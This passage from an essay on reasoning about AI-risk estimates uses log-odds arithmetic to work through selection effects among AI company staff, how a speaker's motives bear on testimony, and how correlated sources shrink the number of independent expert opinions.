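|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 2% | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| Recruits before joining | 6% | 0.064 | −2.75 |
| The same people two years later | 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |

The gap between the field and the company's staff is 1.69. About two-thirds of it (1.14) existed before anyone joined, so that part is a selection effect. In percentage points, the selection effect would look smaller, at four of the eight points, or half the gap.

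The remaining 0.55, which multiplies the odds by about 1.74, arose at the company, but it still mixes evidence with the influence of colleagues. Even if all of it came from private evidence, an average researcher who saw the same evidence and judged it the same way would raise their estimate from 2% to only about 3.4%.

Outside reviewers could help show how much of the employees' 0.55 rise in log-odds came from evidence. Suppose the reviewers also started at 6%, saw the same results, and moved to 7.5%, a rise of 0.24. Evidence would then account for a little over two-fifths of the employees' change, and colleagues, incentives and daily work for the rest.

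The calculation assumes that the average estimate in the rest of the field did not change. If it had risen from 2% to 3% over the same two years, a rise of 0.42 in log-odds, public news could explain most of the employees' change. A study would also have to track people who leave. If recruits who stopped worrying tended to quit, the average among those who stayed would rise even if none of them had changed their minds.

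A selection effect does not show that the recruits were wrong when they arrived, since they may have read more of the arguments than most researchers.

The 2023 collaboration also looks less successful when measured in log-odds. The gap between the two medians narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.81 to 5.34.

A job may also change how sure people are without changing their estimate. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability hides ignorance, which it considers the main kind of uncertainty about AI risk. After two years of seeing inside evidence, a company researcher might narrow their range from 1–30% to 4–9% but still report 6% as their estimate. If a study recorded only the 6%, it would look as if the researcher had learned nothing from that evidence.

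People can also become surer without learning anything. *Deliberation and confidence change* cites evidence that endorsing a claim makes people believe it more. An employee who regularly defends the company's view of AI risk in public could become surer of it for that reason alone, and so could a professor who regularly dismisses the risk as hype.

### Motives and truth

An expert's institutional position can influence a belief without making it false. A locksmith who says a lock is easy to pick may be right even though he wants to sell a better one. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy.

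A person's motives affect how strongly their claim counts as evidence. Its strength depends on how much more likely they are to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a company would warn of catastrophe with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 80% if it weren't, because warnings make its products sound powerful. The warning should then multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which would raise an estimate of 2% to about 2.2%. If the company were equally likely to warn in either case, the estimate should stay at 2%.

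A motive can therefore make testimony worthless, leaving the listener to rely on other evidence. Lowering the risk estimate because of a company's warning makes sense only if the listener thinks companies are less likely to warn when the danger is real. That might be true of a company that hides its worst results, but wanting publicity doesn't imply it.

*Big bang, low bar* criticizes a *Nature* editorial for making this kind of mistake about AI. The editorial called talk of all-powerful machines "a magician’s sleight of hand" that benefits technology firms. The paper replies that some of the field's leading scientists share the concern, including Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. Suspicion about companies' sales tactics doesn't answer Russell's arguments. But the paper's reply relies on his standing, which doesn't show that his arguments are right.

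The same rule protects people who give low estimates. LeCun's company would benefit if today's leading systems turned out to be a dead end, but they may in fact be one. Industry toxicologists had an interest in doubting animal tests, but they also had a sound technical reason to do so. In both cases, the motive is a reason to check the claim more carefully, preferably with help from someone who would gain from the opposite answer.

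### How many witnesses?

When many people at a company agree about a risk, the strength of their agreement as evidence depends on how independently they formed their views.

Suppose researchers are twice as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it isn't. Each independent warning then doubles the odds that the danger is real. If ten researchers each examined different evidence and all gave warnings, the odds would rise by a factor of 1,024, and a listener who initially gave the danger a 2% chance of being real should end up above 95%. If all ten had instead read the same internal memo and added no checks of their own, their warnings would double the odds only once, and the listener should end up at about 4%.

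Real colleagues fall somewhere in between. They share some sources, and each has also seen things that the others haven't. A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth when its members are equally reliable and their errors are equally correlated:

independent opinions = people / (1 + (people − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between people's opinions is 0.5, ten people provide about as much information as 1.8 independent opinions, and a thousand provide about as much as 2. Adding more colleagues who share the same sources soon adds little.

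This applies to every group, including those that see little risk. Academics who learned from the same teachers about the history of unmet promises in AI are not independent of each other either. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration were recruited partly through recommendations from the project's funder, and superforecasters spend much of their time talking to other superforecasters.

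Combining opinions is still worthwhile when people's errors differ. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, so some of the individual errors must have differed and canceled out.

A survey could estimate how much experts depend on each other by asking which results, papers or people most influenced their estimates. If forty employees of one company all named the same internal experiment, the obvious next step would be for someone outside the company to repeat it.
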